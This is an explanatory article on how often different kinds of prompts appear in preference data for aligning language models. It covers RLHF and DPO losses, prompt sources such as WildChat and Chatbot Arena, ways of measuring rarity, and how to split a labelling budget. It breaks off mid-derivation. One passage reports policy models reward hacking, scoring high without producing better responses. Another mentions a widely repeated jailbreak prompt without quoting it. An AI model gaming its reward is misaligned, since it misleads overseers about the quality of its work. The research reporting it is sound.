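# Rare prompts in preference data for aligning language models

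## How prompts enter preference training

Preference data consists of prompts, each with two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. A prompt is the text that a user or annotator gives a language model to answer. Developers use preference data to align language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model trained only on web text continues the text it receives, and the comparisons push it towards the answers people want. The mix of prompts in preference data differs from the mix people send in everyday use. Some kinds are far more common in training than in use, and others hardly appear in training at all. Developers therefore have to decide, deliberately or by default, how much weight to give rare prompts, and researchers disagree about whether it should be less or more than those prompts' share of everyday use.

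### Making a preference pair

Collecting preference data starts with a prompt. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user who wants a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with the letter g. The developers sample responses by running the model several times on the same prompt. The poems differ because the model picks each word partly by chance. An annotator compares two of them and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected, which is quick if only one poem keeps to the letter g. "Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred that response to the other. Lambert points out that both may be wrong, and a model can still learn from the comparison.

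*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the project that set the pattern for the industry. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so one prompt could supply a lot of data. The contractors skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would have reversed more than a quarter of the labels.

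### From comparisons to a trained model

To turn comparisons into something a computer can optimise, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of their matches. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for the prompt $x$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)$$

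Here $r^*(x,y)$ is a hidden reward that measures how good response $y$ is as an answer to $x$, and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The label probabilities depend only on this gap. When the gap is 0, both responses are equally likely to be preferred. The better response is preferred 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3.

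One way to use the data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard version. Developers first train a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

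where $\mathcal{D}$ is the preference data, $y_w$ the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the data. The loss falls as the reward model scores chosen responses further above rejected ones. In the second stage the policy, meaning the language model that the developers want to align, answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy close to a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. Nobody has to label the prompts of the second stage, so they need not be the prompts of the first.

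Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, and $Z(x)$ is a factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term is $Z(x)$, which would require a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. Write $\rho(y)$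 for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which tells how many times as likely response $y$ is under the policy in training as under the reference model. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big)$$

with $\theta$ for the parameters of the policy under training. The expression inside the large parentheses is the reward gap that the policy itself implies. It grows when training makes the chosen response more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one.

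In both losses, a prompt's frequency enters through the average over $\mathcal{D}$. A kind of prompt that supplies 1% of the pairs supplies 1% of the terms in that average, unless somebody reweights them, but its share of the effect on the parameters can be quite different. Rafailov and colleagues derived the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how a training step moves the parameters, and found that each pair's contribution is multiplied by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$, where gap is the implied gap. This factor is 0.5 for a pair with a gap of 0. It drops to about 0.05 once the policy ranks the pair as the annotator did by a gap of 3, and it is about 0.95 if the policy ranks the pair the other way by 3. A common kind of prompt therefore adds little to the gradient once the policy ranks its pairs correctly by a wide gap, even if there are many of them. The factor is largest for pairs that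 the policy ranks opposite to the annotator, and these include pairs that the annotator mislabeled.

### Where developers choose the prompts

RLHF can use different prompts for labelling, for training the policy, and for evaluating the result. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts, some from customers of OpenAI's API and some written by the contractors. They then trained the policy with PPO on 31,000 prompts, all from customers, and ran the main evaluation on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They also took at most 200 prompts from any one user. This cap is sensible, but it moves the training distribution (how often each kind of prompt occurs in the data) away from actual use, because it reduces the share of prompts from heavy users. The customers' prompts also came from a web page for trying out the models, not from finished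 products.

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023), a simulator for research on preference training, draws 10,000 prompts for labelling and 20,000 for PPO from the same collection, then evaluates on 805 prompts from elsewhere. With DPO, the prompts chosen for labelling are also the ones used to train the policy, because the policy learns directly from the labelled pairs.

The deployment distribution, or how often each kind of prompt occurs when people use the model, is the only prompt distribution that developers don't choose. A prompt shift occurs when it differs from the training distribution. In one scenario in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*, the training data mixes science-fiction and science prompts, but the test data contains only science prompts.

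Most experiments never observe deployment at all, and a benchmark stands in for it. Three recur in this literature:

- AlpacaEval 2 uses the 805 *AlpacaFarm* prompts, which come from five public test sets in a mix meant to resemble what visitors typed into a web demonstration of the Alpaca model.
- Arena-Hard consists of 500 prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, picked from 200,000 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.
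- WildBench holds 1,024 tasks that Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, drew from logs of a million real chatbot conversations, after removing tasks that every one of three judging models had rated easy.

On AlpacaEval 2, a judging model compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Because such judges favor long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a regression that predicts the verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, then sets the length term to zero to get a length-controlled win rate. Telling the GPT-4 Turbo baseline to be brief or thorough moved its raw win rate between 23% and 64%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 42% and 52%.

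The choice of benchmark can bias a study's conclusions about rare prompts before any training starts. Lin and colleagues found that coding tasks make up 6% of AlpacaEval and over 57% of Arena-Hard. They matched WildBench to the mix of tasks in its source logs. Dropping unusual programming prompts from the training data will barely change AlpacaEval scores.

### Rare, complex, difficult and low-quality prompts

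Papers on this subject often use "hard" or "unusual" for properties that have little to do with one another. Rarity depends on a service's users, so the same prompt can be rare on one service and routine on another. When the InstructGPT contractors sorted customers' prompts by use, 45.6% were requests to generate text and only 1.9% were requests to extract something from a text. "List every place name in the paragraph below" is therefore a rare kind of prompt on that service, but an easy one. A request for a short story that will make a ten-year-old laugh belongs to the most common kind, yet it may well be difficult for a small model if difficulty is measured by how often readers prefer its story to a stronger model's.

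A prompt's complexity can be judged from its text. For example, a real user in the WildBench logs asked for an essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit that was beautiful and poetic, rich in data, and included references to ancient Indian history. This prompt is complex because it sets several requirements at once, and it stays complex however good models become.

A prompt's difficulty depends on the model answering it and on how the answer is measured. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) includes a request for ten sentences that end with the word "apple". This prompt is difficult for a model that gets six of the ten right, but no longer difficult for a successor that gets all ten. It is hardly complex, though. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, tagged it as specific, creative and related to the real world, but not as complex.

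Measures of difficulty vary. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) call a preference pair difficult if its DPO loss stays high for a copy of the model trained on other pairs. As a check, they use the "learned step", the point in training after which the model reliably ranks the pair as the annotator did. Both measures depend on the responses as well as the prompt, so a plain prompt can count as difficult merely because its two responses are about equally good. In the ByteDance study *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead look for prompts on which the model's response scores low against a reference answer.

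Li and colleagues filtered out trivial or poorly defined prompts, such as "hi". This is a low-quality prompt because no response to it is clearly right, but it is surely not rare. A judging model gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for domain knowledge, and they kept only prompts with six or more points. A clear, simple question also fails that test, which shows how easily a filter can confuse low-quality prompts with other kinds.

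### The dispute

One argument against unusual prompts is that labels cost money, and a label spent on a rare request can't go to one that thousands of people make every day. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, raise a related objection to methods that train for the worst plausible mix of data. These methods can put weight on highly unlikely prompts, so the policy is optimised for "practically irrelevant regions" and improves more slowly on the data it actually encounters. Another argument is that unusual prompts add noise, because annotators with little to go on will label almost at random. Gao and colleagues contend that overly difficult pairs are actively harmful.

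There is good evidence that preference labels are noisy, but less evidence that unusual prompts cause the noise. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of a well-known set of human comparisons from Anthropic. They attributed 28% of the disagreement among their own annotators to subjective questions, such as requests for travel tips from a user the annotator knows nothing about. Most of the rest came from annotators applying different criteria (29%) or different thresholds (37%). Requests for travel tips are common, and none of these figures link the noise to rare prompts.

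Those who favour unusual prompts reply that a model soon learns the common ones, after which further copies teach it very little. The shrinking factor in the DPO gradient expresses this argument mathematically. Shen and colleagues found something similar at scale. They added 5 million prompts to the 1 million they had been using to train a policy, and performance did not improve. On about 90% of the new prompts, the model's responses already scored higher than the reference answers. They argue that the remaining information is in the low-scoring prompts, where the differences between better and worse responses are finer, and they then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts.

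Shen and colleagues' result supports the "soon learnt" argument less directly than it might seem. When they read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and had earned their scores by reward hacking, that is, by using patterns that raise the score without improving the response. This is a reason to prefer prompts on which the score is harder to fake, which are not necessarily the prompts the policy has yet to master. The result also does not address rare prompts, because the study selected prompts by score and not by how often users send them. Gao and colleagues, on the opposite side, selected by loss.

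The two camps can also draw opposite conclusions from the same pair. Suppose the loss on a pair remains high late in training. The chosen response may be better for a reason the policy has not yet learned, in which case the pair is among the most valuable in the collection. Or the two responses may be equally good, in which case the true reward gap is zero and the policy can lower its loss only by memorising a random label. The loss on that one pair is the same in either case, so telling them apart takes a second annotator, a larger model or a closer reading.

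## Where the prompts come from and which are rare

Developers can pay people to write prompts, generate them with a language model, record what users type into a chatbot, or take them from a public comparison site such as Chatbot Arena. These sources produce very different mixes of tasks, so a prompt that is common in one collection may be rare in another. Judging whether a prompt is rare also requires data on everyday use, and little of that data was public until 2025.

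### Prompts made for training

InstructGPT started with prompts written by contractors, because users of the original GPT-3 seldom typed instructions into it. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors for a varied set of arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and tasks matching the uses customers had described when applying for access. Once an early version was online, its users supplied most of the prompts. Almost half of those were requests to generate text, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% brainstorming, 8.4% chat, 6.6% rewriting and 4.2% summarising.

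The academic datasets of the time had a different mix of tasks. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large compilations of such datasets, and compared the results with a baseline trained on contractors' demonstrations. Its contractors preferred InstructGPT to that baseline 73% of the time, but preferred the FLAN and T0 models to it less than 30% of the time. The mix of tasks probably explains only part of this gap, since InstructGPT had also learned from rankings.

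People who write prompts for a dataset also make fewer objectionable requests than chatbot users do. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) compared their log of a million chatbot conversations with Dolly, a set of 15,011 prompts by expert writers, and Open Assistant, which holds 46,283 conversations from 13,500 contributors. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in the log, 0.53% in Open Assistant and practically none in Dolly.

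Companies disclose little about their current practice. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model's developers have released both their full human preference data and an account of how they collected it. The largest recent releases of human preference data are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections, and HelpSteer2 has only about 10,000 prompts. Lambert adds that writing prompts is now one of the main things developers pay people to do, because the prompts determine which topics the model trains on.

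A model can also write the prompts. In *R.I.P.*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show a model eight prompts from a pool already filtered for quality and have it write a similar one. They discard a new prompt if its wording overlaps heavily with an existing one, or if it contains a word such as "image", "picture" or "graph", and then run the quality filter again. The overlap rule probably removes common kinds of prompt most, since the hundredth request for a birthday poem is likely to resemble an earlier one. The keyword rule makes sense for a model that handles only text, but it also removes questions about graph theory. Requests involving pictures are also no longer unusual. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts multimedia at 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, and at more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

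Other synthetic methods favour complex prompts. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes methods used by Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. In one, a model reads a well-written text and writes a request that the text would answer well, turning the text's features into requirements. In another, models add requirements of more than 30 types to existing prompts. The prompts in Alpaca, an early synthetic collection of 52,002, are simpler. They average 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 296 for user messages in WildChat, though some very long messages raise the WildChat average.

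### Logs of real use

To build WildChat, Zhao and colleagues ran two free chatbots, one on GPT-3.5 and one on GPT-4, from April 2023 to May 2024. Visitors needed no account but had to agree to the release of their chats, which came from about 205,000 IP addresses. In a sample of English conversations, they classified 61.9% of opening prompts as creative writing or help with writing, 13.6% as analysis, 6.7% as coding, 6.3% as factual questions and 6.1% as mathematics.

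Free, anonymous access affects who contributes data. Around 30% of the data came from Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. Some users also sent the same prompt repeatedly. One popular jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model produce content it would normally refuse, appears 3,903 times in the data but came from only 211 users.

Yu and colleagues started with more than 250,000 WildChat prompts for training. Around 70,000 of them, more than a quarter, opened with the same template, "As a prompt generator for a generative AI called 'Midjourney'", and asked for descriptions to feed to that image generator. Yu and colleagues removed these and kept 190,000 prompts, all in English. This one request made up a larger share of the raw pool than coding, factual questions and mathematics together do of Zhao and colleagues' sample, so anyone who treated the raw pool as a picture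 of everyday use would have given it too much weight. The template may also inflate Zhao and colleagues' figure for writing, if their classifier counted image descriptions as creative writing.

OpenAI had guarded against such repetition in the InstructGPT data by removing prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. As a result, the cleaned data no longer shows how often customers used a template. 70,000 requests for an image description reflect real demand if they come from 70,000 people who each need one, but not if they come from one person's script. Without reliable user identities in the log, researchers can't tell these cases apart.

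ShareGPT, another common source, holds chats that ChatGPT users chose to publish. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) reports that coding makes up 19.9% of ShareGPT prompts and writing assistance 21.3%. People presumably publish answers that impressed them, so prompts that ChatGPT answered badly may be rarer in ShareGPT than in everyday ChatGPT use.

The best-known log from a comparison site is LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations that LMSYS collected on Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration page. About 210,000 users contributed, and 78% of the turns are in English, compared with 53% in WildChat. Some visitors come to test the models rather than to get an answer they need, so puzzles and trick questions are probably more common there than on an ordinary chatbot. Arena-Hard doesn't represent the site's overall mix because its prompts were chosen to be demanding.

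A log holds prompts but no preference pairs, and turning it into preference data changes the mix of prompts again. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with the 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat. GPT-4 searched them for signs of satisfaction, such as "thank you", or dissatisfaction, such as "revise it", and found one or the other in 12.8%. The prompt for each case was the conversation up to the answer the user reacted to. This produced 20,281 preference pairs with prompts averaging 929 tokens, compared with 159 in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of about 61,000 conversations labelled by GPT-4.

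Conversations with a complaint outnumbered those with a sign of satisfaction by 13,582 to 5,447. WildFeedback therefore over-represents difficult prompts, if "difficult" means that the user was unhappy with ChatGPT's answer, and it excludes users who left without giving feedback. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) found that WildChat conversations from Australian addresses averaged 3.13 turns for tutoring but only 1.35 for translation, the most frequent task. Because WildFeedback requires several turns, translation requests are likely to be much rarer in it than in WildChat.

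### Comparison with everyday use

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of ordinary use, draws on a far larger pool of users than earlier studies of chatbot conversations. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, and used a model to assign each message to one of 24 categories. Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, stayed at roughly 29% of use. Requests for information rose from 14% to 24% in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%.

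The table compares these figures with the logs and with The Decoder's figure for coding with Claude, Anthropic's model. The sources use different categories, so only the large differences are informative.

| Source | Period | Writing | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | published 2023 | 21.3% | 19.9% |
| WildChat, English prompts | 2023–24 | 61.9% | 6.7% |
| WildChat, Australian addresses | 2023–25 | 33.2% | 6.1% |
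| ChatGPT, consumer plans | 2024–25 | 36%, falling to 24% | 4.2% |
| Claude | February 2026 | – | 35% |

Programming is the leading use of Claude but a minor use of ChatGPT. The ChatGPT figure depends on which users and products are counted. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% to about 5% of ChatGPT messages in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suspect that programmers had moved to coding tools outside the chat window. Their sample excludes business accounts, logged-out visitors, minors, deleted chats and users who opted out of sharing data for training. OpenAI's current usage page, *Signals individual data*, also excludes company accounts, as well as the coding product Codex, and OpenAI warns that the data probably under-represent business and technical uses.

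Ma and colleagues used OpenAI's categories to classify 37,845 Australian conversations from an extended version of WildChat, so they could compare them with ChatGPT messages worldwide under the same definitions. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of the Australian conversations, against 28.8% of the ChatGPT messages. Requests for the model to produce something, as opposed to asking for information or expressing a feeling, made up 74.8% against 39.8%. Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may use chatbots differently, but warn that the samples are not strictly comparable. The peculiarities of the WildChat log seem to me at least as likely an explanation.

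Self-expression (chitchat, personal reflection and role play) stayed mostly below 10% through 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. There were about 1,350 conversations a month on average, so a few heavy users could have caused the jump. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the conversations. People elsewhere connecting through Australian servers would explain that share at least as well as Australia's population does.

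Some kinds of prompt trade places between training data and use:

- **Editing.** About two-thirds of ChatGPT's writing requests ask it to change text that the user supplies. In the InstructGPT data, requests for new text outnumbered rewriting and summarising by about four to one.
- **Mathematics.** It makes up about 20% of Baichuan's data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference training, whereas calculations make up 3% of ChatGPT messages.
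- **Current events.** Baichuan removes time-sensitive prompts from its preference data, although they are part of the fast-growing category of requests for information.
- **Spanish.** It is the leading language on ChatGPT after English, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users now mainly write in a language other than English. Yet Spanish accounts for 2.7% of turns in WildChat, against 17.6% in Open Assistant.

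Some of these gaps are deliberate. At Baichuan, Lin and colleagues test the model on each prompt category during reinforcement learning and use the results to adjust that category's share, so the mix reflects the model's weaknesses rather than users' habits. They kept only Chinese and English prompts for annotation because their annotators could read only those languages, then added open datasets to cover others.

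### Measuring rarity

The simplest way to measure rarity is to label every prompt by topic and count the labels, but the result depends heavily on how narrow the labels are. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT use into seven broad topics, and the top three cover about 77% of it. Anthropic (2026) used the much narrower tasks in its Economic Index and found that the ten most common covered only 19% of traffic on Claude.ai. Discarding every prompt outside those ten tasks as unusual would therefore remove most of what people ask.

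Labelling errors also matter more for small categories. Games and role play make up 0.4% of ChatGPT messages. Suppose a classifier recognises nine in ten of these and wrongly adds one in 200 of all other messages. It would report a share of about 0.86%, and more than half of the messages under that label would be mislabelled. Baichuan's classifier reached 90% accuracy overall, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on any one rare kind of prompt. Lin and colleagues also pruned rare labels while drawing up their list, so their labels can't be used to count those kinds of prompt.

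A second method needs no list of topics. An embedding model converts each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. Developers can then group the vectors into clusters and treat small clusters as rare kinds, or measure the density around each prompt directly. For a log of $N$ prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, a simple version is

$$f_h(x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\,i : \lVert e(x)-e(x_i)\rVert \le h\,\}\big|$$

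where $e(x)$ is the vector for prompt $x$, and $f_h(x)$ is the share of the log that lies within distance $h$ of it. If $h$ is close to zero, a prompt with unique wording has a frequency of $1/N$, and nearly everything is equally rare. If $h$ is larger than any distance in the log, every prompt has a frequency of 1 and nothing is rare. The useful values lie in between, and the ranking of two prompts can reverse as $h$ changes.

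Distance also depends on what the embedding model treats as similar. Many prompts, including the Midjourney requests, combine a fixed instruction with changing material. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary embeddings capture the overall meaning but often miss the repeated instruction, so a request for a picture of a castle could be placed near a history question about castles. They clustered prompts coarsely and then finely, picked out prompts with and without matching templates, and trained a new embedding model to tell them apart. They report that prompts selected this way gave better results than before with half the data.

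Zhao and colleagues used likelihood instead. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the opening prompts of each dataset, then measured the probability each copy assigned to the prompts in the other datasets. A low probability means that the training set contained few similar prompts. The WildChat copy predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT prompts better than any copy except the one trained on the dataset in question. So WildChat has good coverage despite its skewed frequencies, although its size probably helped. Likelihood also depends on wording, so a misspelt version of a common question may look rarer than a neatly phrased request of an unusual kind.

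The Australian conversations show how a prompt's rarity depends on how narrowly its category is defined. A fifth of them are requests for information, so a question about an Australian visa belongs to a common category. But Ma and colleagues found only 1,288 conversations that referred to anything specifically Australian, and 12 of those concerned immigration, or about one in 3,000 of all the conversations. The broad category is relevant for teaching a model to answer factual questions clearly, but the 12 immigration conversations are the relevant count for teaching it what a good answer about Australian visas contains.

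## How many labels a rare kind of prompt should get

Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 preference labels and divides them among subjects in proportion to everyday use. If one request in 3,000 concerns Australian visas, that subject gets about three labels. Whether three is too few depends on how much each further label would improve the model's answers about visas, and on how much it learns about them from labels on other subjects.

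### When a kind's share of the training data matters

Sort the prompts into kinds, and write $q_k$ for the share of training pairs that belong to kind $k$. The training loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_k q_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_k(\theta)$ is the average loss on pairs of kind $k$.

The weights $q_k$ matter only if different kinds of prompt are fit best by different parameters. A flexible enough model can reach the lowest loss on every kind with a single set of parameters, which also minimises the weighted sum for any positive weights. With ample labels for every kind, raising one kind's share from 5% to 20% would change how fast such a model learns that kind but hardly affect the final result.

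At the other extreme is a reward model with a single adjustable number, such as a bonus for length. Suppose the best bonus is 0 on common prompts and 1 on rare ones. With a squared loss, training settles on a bonus equal to the rare prompts' share of the labels. At a share of 5%, the squared error is 0.90 on rare prompts and 0.0025 on common ones. At 19%, it is 0.66 and 0.036. If 5% of deployment prompts are rare, raising the share from 5% to 19% increases the average error by about 40%, however many labels are collected. A model that must use one setting for both kinds of prompt does best on average when the weights in its loss match the deployment distribution.

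Limited capacity can also keep a model from learning a rare kind of prompt at all. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares a language model to someone packing a knapsack, because it gains most by using its capacity where each unit reduces the loss most. A small dataset full of facts is worth learning only once its share of the mixture, or the size of the model, passes a threshold, and below that it may bring no benefit. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) adds that the capacity a model devotes to each domain doesn't grow in proportion to the model's size, so a mixture that suits a small model may not suit a large one. Both papers study how models learn text and facts, but preference training may have no such sharp thresholds.

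### The best split of a fixed budget

A kind's share of the data also determines how many labels it has, and therefore how precisely the model can learn what people prefer. To isolate this effect, suppose that each kind has its own parameters and that nothing transfers between kinds. After $n_k$ labels, the squared error on kind $k$ is $s_k^2/n_k$, where $s_k$ measures the noise in a single label. With deployment shares $p_k$ and a budget of $n$ labels, the average error is

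$$E = \sum_k p_k\,\frac{s_k^2}{n_k}, \qquad \sum_k n_k = n$$

One more label for kind $k$ lowers $E$ by about $p_k s_k^2/n_k^2$. At the best split this amount is the same for every kind, because otherwise the developer could lower the average by moving a label from one kind to another. Setting the amounts equal gives

$$n_k = n\,\frac{s_k\sqrt{p_k}}{\sum_j s_j\sqrt{p_j}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, there are 10,000 labels, the common and rare kinds make up 95% and 5% of deployment prompts, and both have equal noise. The square roots of the shares are about 0.975 and 0.224. Dividing the second by their sum gives 0.224/1.198, so the rare kind should get about 19% of the labels. The table gives errors in units of $s^2/10{,}000$.

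| Split | Common labels | Rare labels | Common error | Rare error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,500 | 500 | 1.05 | 20.00 | 2.00 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Best | 8,134 | 1,866 | 1.23 | 5.36 | 1.44 |

The average error is about 28% lower than under either of the other splits. Starting from the proportional split, one more label for a rare kind of prompt would reduce the average error 19 times as much as one more for a common kind. But the rule still gives common kinds more labels. A kind that makes up 30% of use is 900 times as common as the visa questions, and it should get 30 times as many labels.

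This rule is easy to confuse with Neyman allocation, a 1934 result about surveys in which $n_k$ is proportional to $s_k p_k$. A survey estimates one number for a whole population, such as average income. The error in a group's average is multiplied by the group's share $p_k$ before it enters that number, so the squared error has weight $p_k^2$. A chatbot user with a visa question gets the full error on visa questions, and $p_k$ only measures how often this happens, so the squared error has weight $p_k$. In the example, Neyman allocation would give the rare kind 5% of the labels.

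Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, derived a more general rule. If the error falls as $s_k^2/n_k^a$, the best number of labels is proportional to $(p_k s_k^2)^{1/(a+1)}$, which gives the square-root rule when $a = 1$. They fitted such curves to five datasets with two groups each, such as history and fantasy books or older and younger patients. The exponent $a$ was about 0.5 for one set of photographs and between 0.02 and 0.21 for the rest. In the example, with $a = 0.5$, the rare kind should get 12% of the labels, the gain over a proportional split shrinks from 28% to about 3%, and an equal split is 18% worse than a proportional one. With $a = 0.1$, the best share is 6% and the gain practically disappears. None of the five datasets contains preference pairs, and some of the losses were not squared errors, so the right exponent for preference data is unknown,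 but the 28% gain is probably optimistic.

The exact share seldom matters much. In the illustration, any share between 10% and 30% for the rare kind keeps the average error within 9% of its minimum. Rolf and colleagues found that average loss was nearly flat over a wide middle range. On the photographs, it rose sharply only when one group's share fell below 10% or rose above 80%. Developers need this tolerance because the inputs used to calculate the best share are hard to estimate. In one test, Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews per genre to choose how to split 40,000 more between two genres. Here they aimed to minimise the larger of the two genres' losses, rather than the average. Over ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

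Errors on some prompts also do more harm than errors on others. If an error on kind $k$ does harm $h_k$, the average harm is $\sum_k p_k h_k s_k^2/n_k$, and the best $n_k$ is proportional to $s_k\sqrt{p_k h_k}$. In the illustration, the rare kind's share of the labels rises to 42% if its errors do ten times as much harm as errors on common prompts, and to 70% if they do a hundred times as much. For severe rare failures, the hard part is estimating $h_k$.

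Labels also differ in price. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to curate preference data, puts the cost of a labelled pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the annotator's time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes. If a label for a prompt of kind $k$ costs $c_k$, the best number of labels for that kind is proportional to $s_k\sqrt{p_k h_k/c_k}$. Suppose rare prompts cost seven times as much to label as common ones because they require an expert, and errors on both are equally harmful. The rare kind should get 8% of the labels, which would take up 38% of the money.

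### Transfer between kinds and noisy labels

The least realistic assumption so far is that labels on one kind of prompt don't help with the other. Labels on tax questions may teach a reward model to prefer answers that point to an official source, which also helps with visa questions. Suppose each label on one kind is worth a fraction $t$ of a label on the other. The best split then makes the *effective* numbers of labels proportional to $s_k\sqrt{p_k}$. In the illustration, the rare kind's share of the budget falls from 19% to 12% if $t$ is 0.1, and to 3% if $t$ is 0.2. Above about 0.23, the best split gives the rare kind no labels of its own, so modest transfer can remove the case for giving rare prompts extra labels.

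Transfer doesn't always have this effect. Rolf and colleagues' model includes a term for what is learned from all the data together, but this term depends only on the total number of labels, so it doesn't affect how best to split them. Their example is a linear model in which two groups share slopes but have different intercepts. All the data help to estimate the slopes, but only a group's own data help to estimate its intercept. The effect of transfer on the best split therefore depends on whether labels on tax questions can replace labels on visa questions or only help with what the two kinds of question have in common.

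Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found a way to predict whether a group's share of the data will matter before collecting the data. They fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when it was fine-tuned without any of them. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on them. A group's share mattered when the pretrained model already represented that group differently. For a model that sorts digits into odd and even, the balance between digits above and below five mattered, but the balance between red and green digits made almost no difference.

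A group that was scarce in pretraining, or on which the model did badly at first, didn't reliably benefit from a larger share. By analogy, a developer could check how far the model separates visa prompts from other official enquiries before paying for visa labels. However, Alloula and colleagues studied only classification with two classes and left mixtures for general-purpose language models to future work.

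The square-root rule gives noisier kinds of prompt more labels, because they need more to reach the same precision. Suppose a quarter of the labels on rare prompts flip at random. When two responses are nearly tied, each label on a rare prompt then carries a quarter of the usual information, which doubles $s_k$ and raises the rare kind's best share from 19% to 31%.

This can't continue indefinitely. If annotators toss a coin, $s_k$ is infinite and the rule would spend the whole budget on labels that teach nothing. It goes wrong because it ignores what the model knows beforehand. Let $v_k$ be the squared error on kind $k$ before it has any labels of its own. That starting knowledge is worth $m_k = s_k^2/v_k$ labels, the error becomes $s_k^2/(m_k+n_k)$, and the best split is

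$$n_k = \max\big(0,\; C\,s_k\sqrt{p_k} - m_k\big)$$

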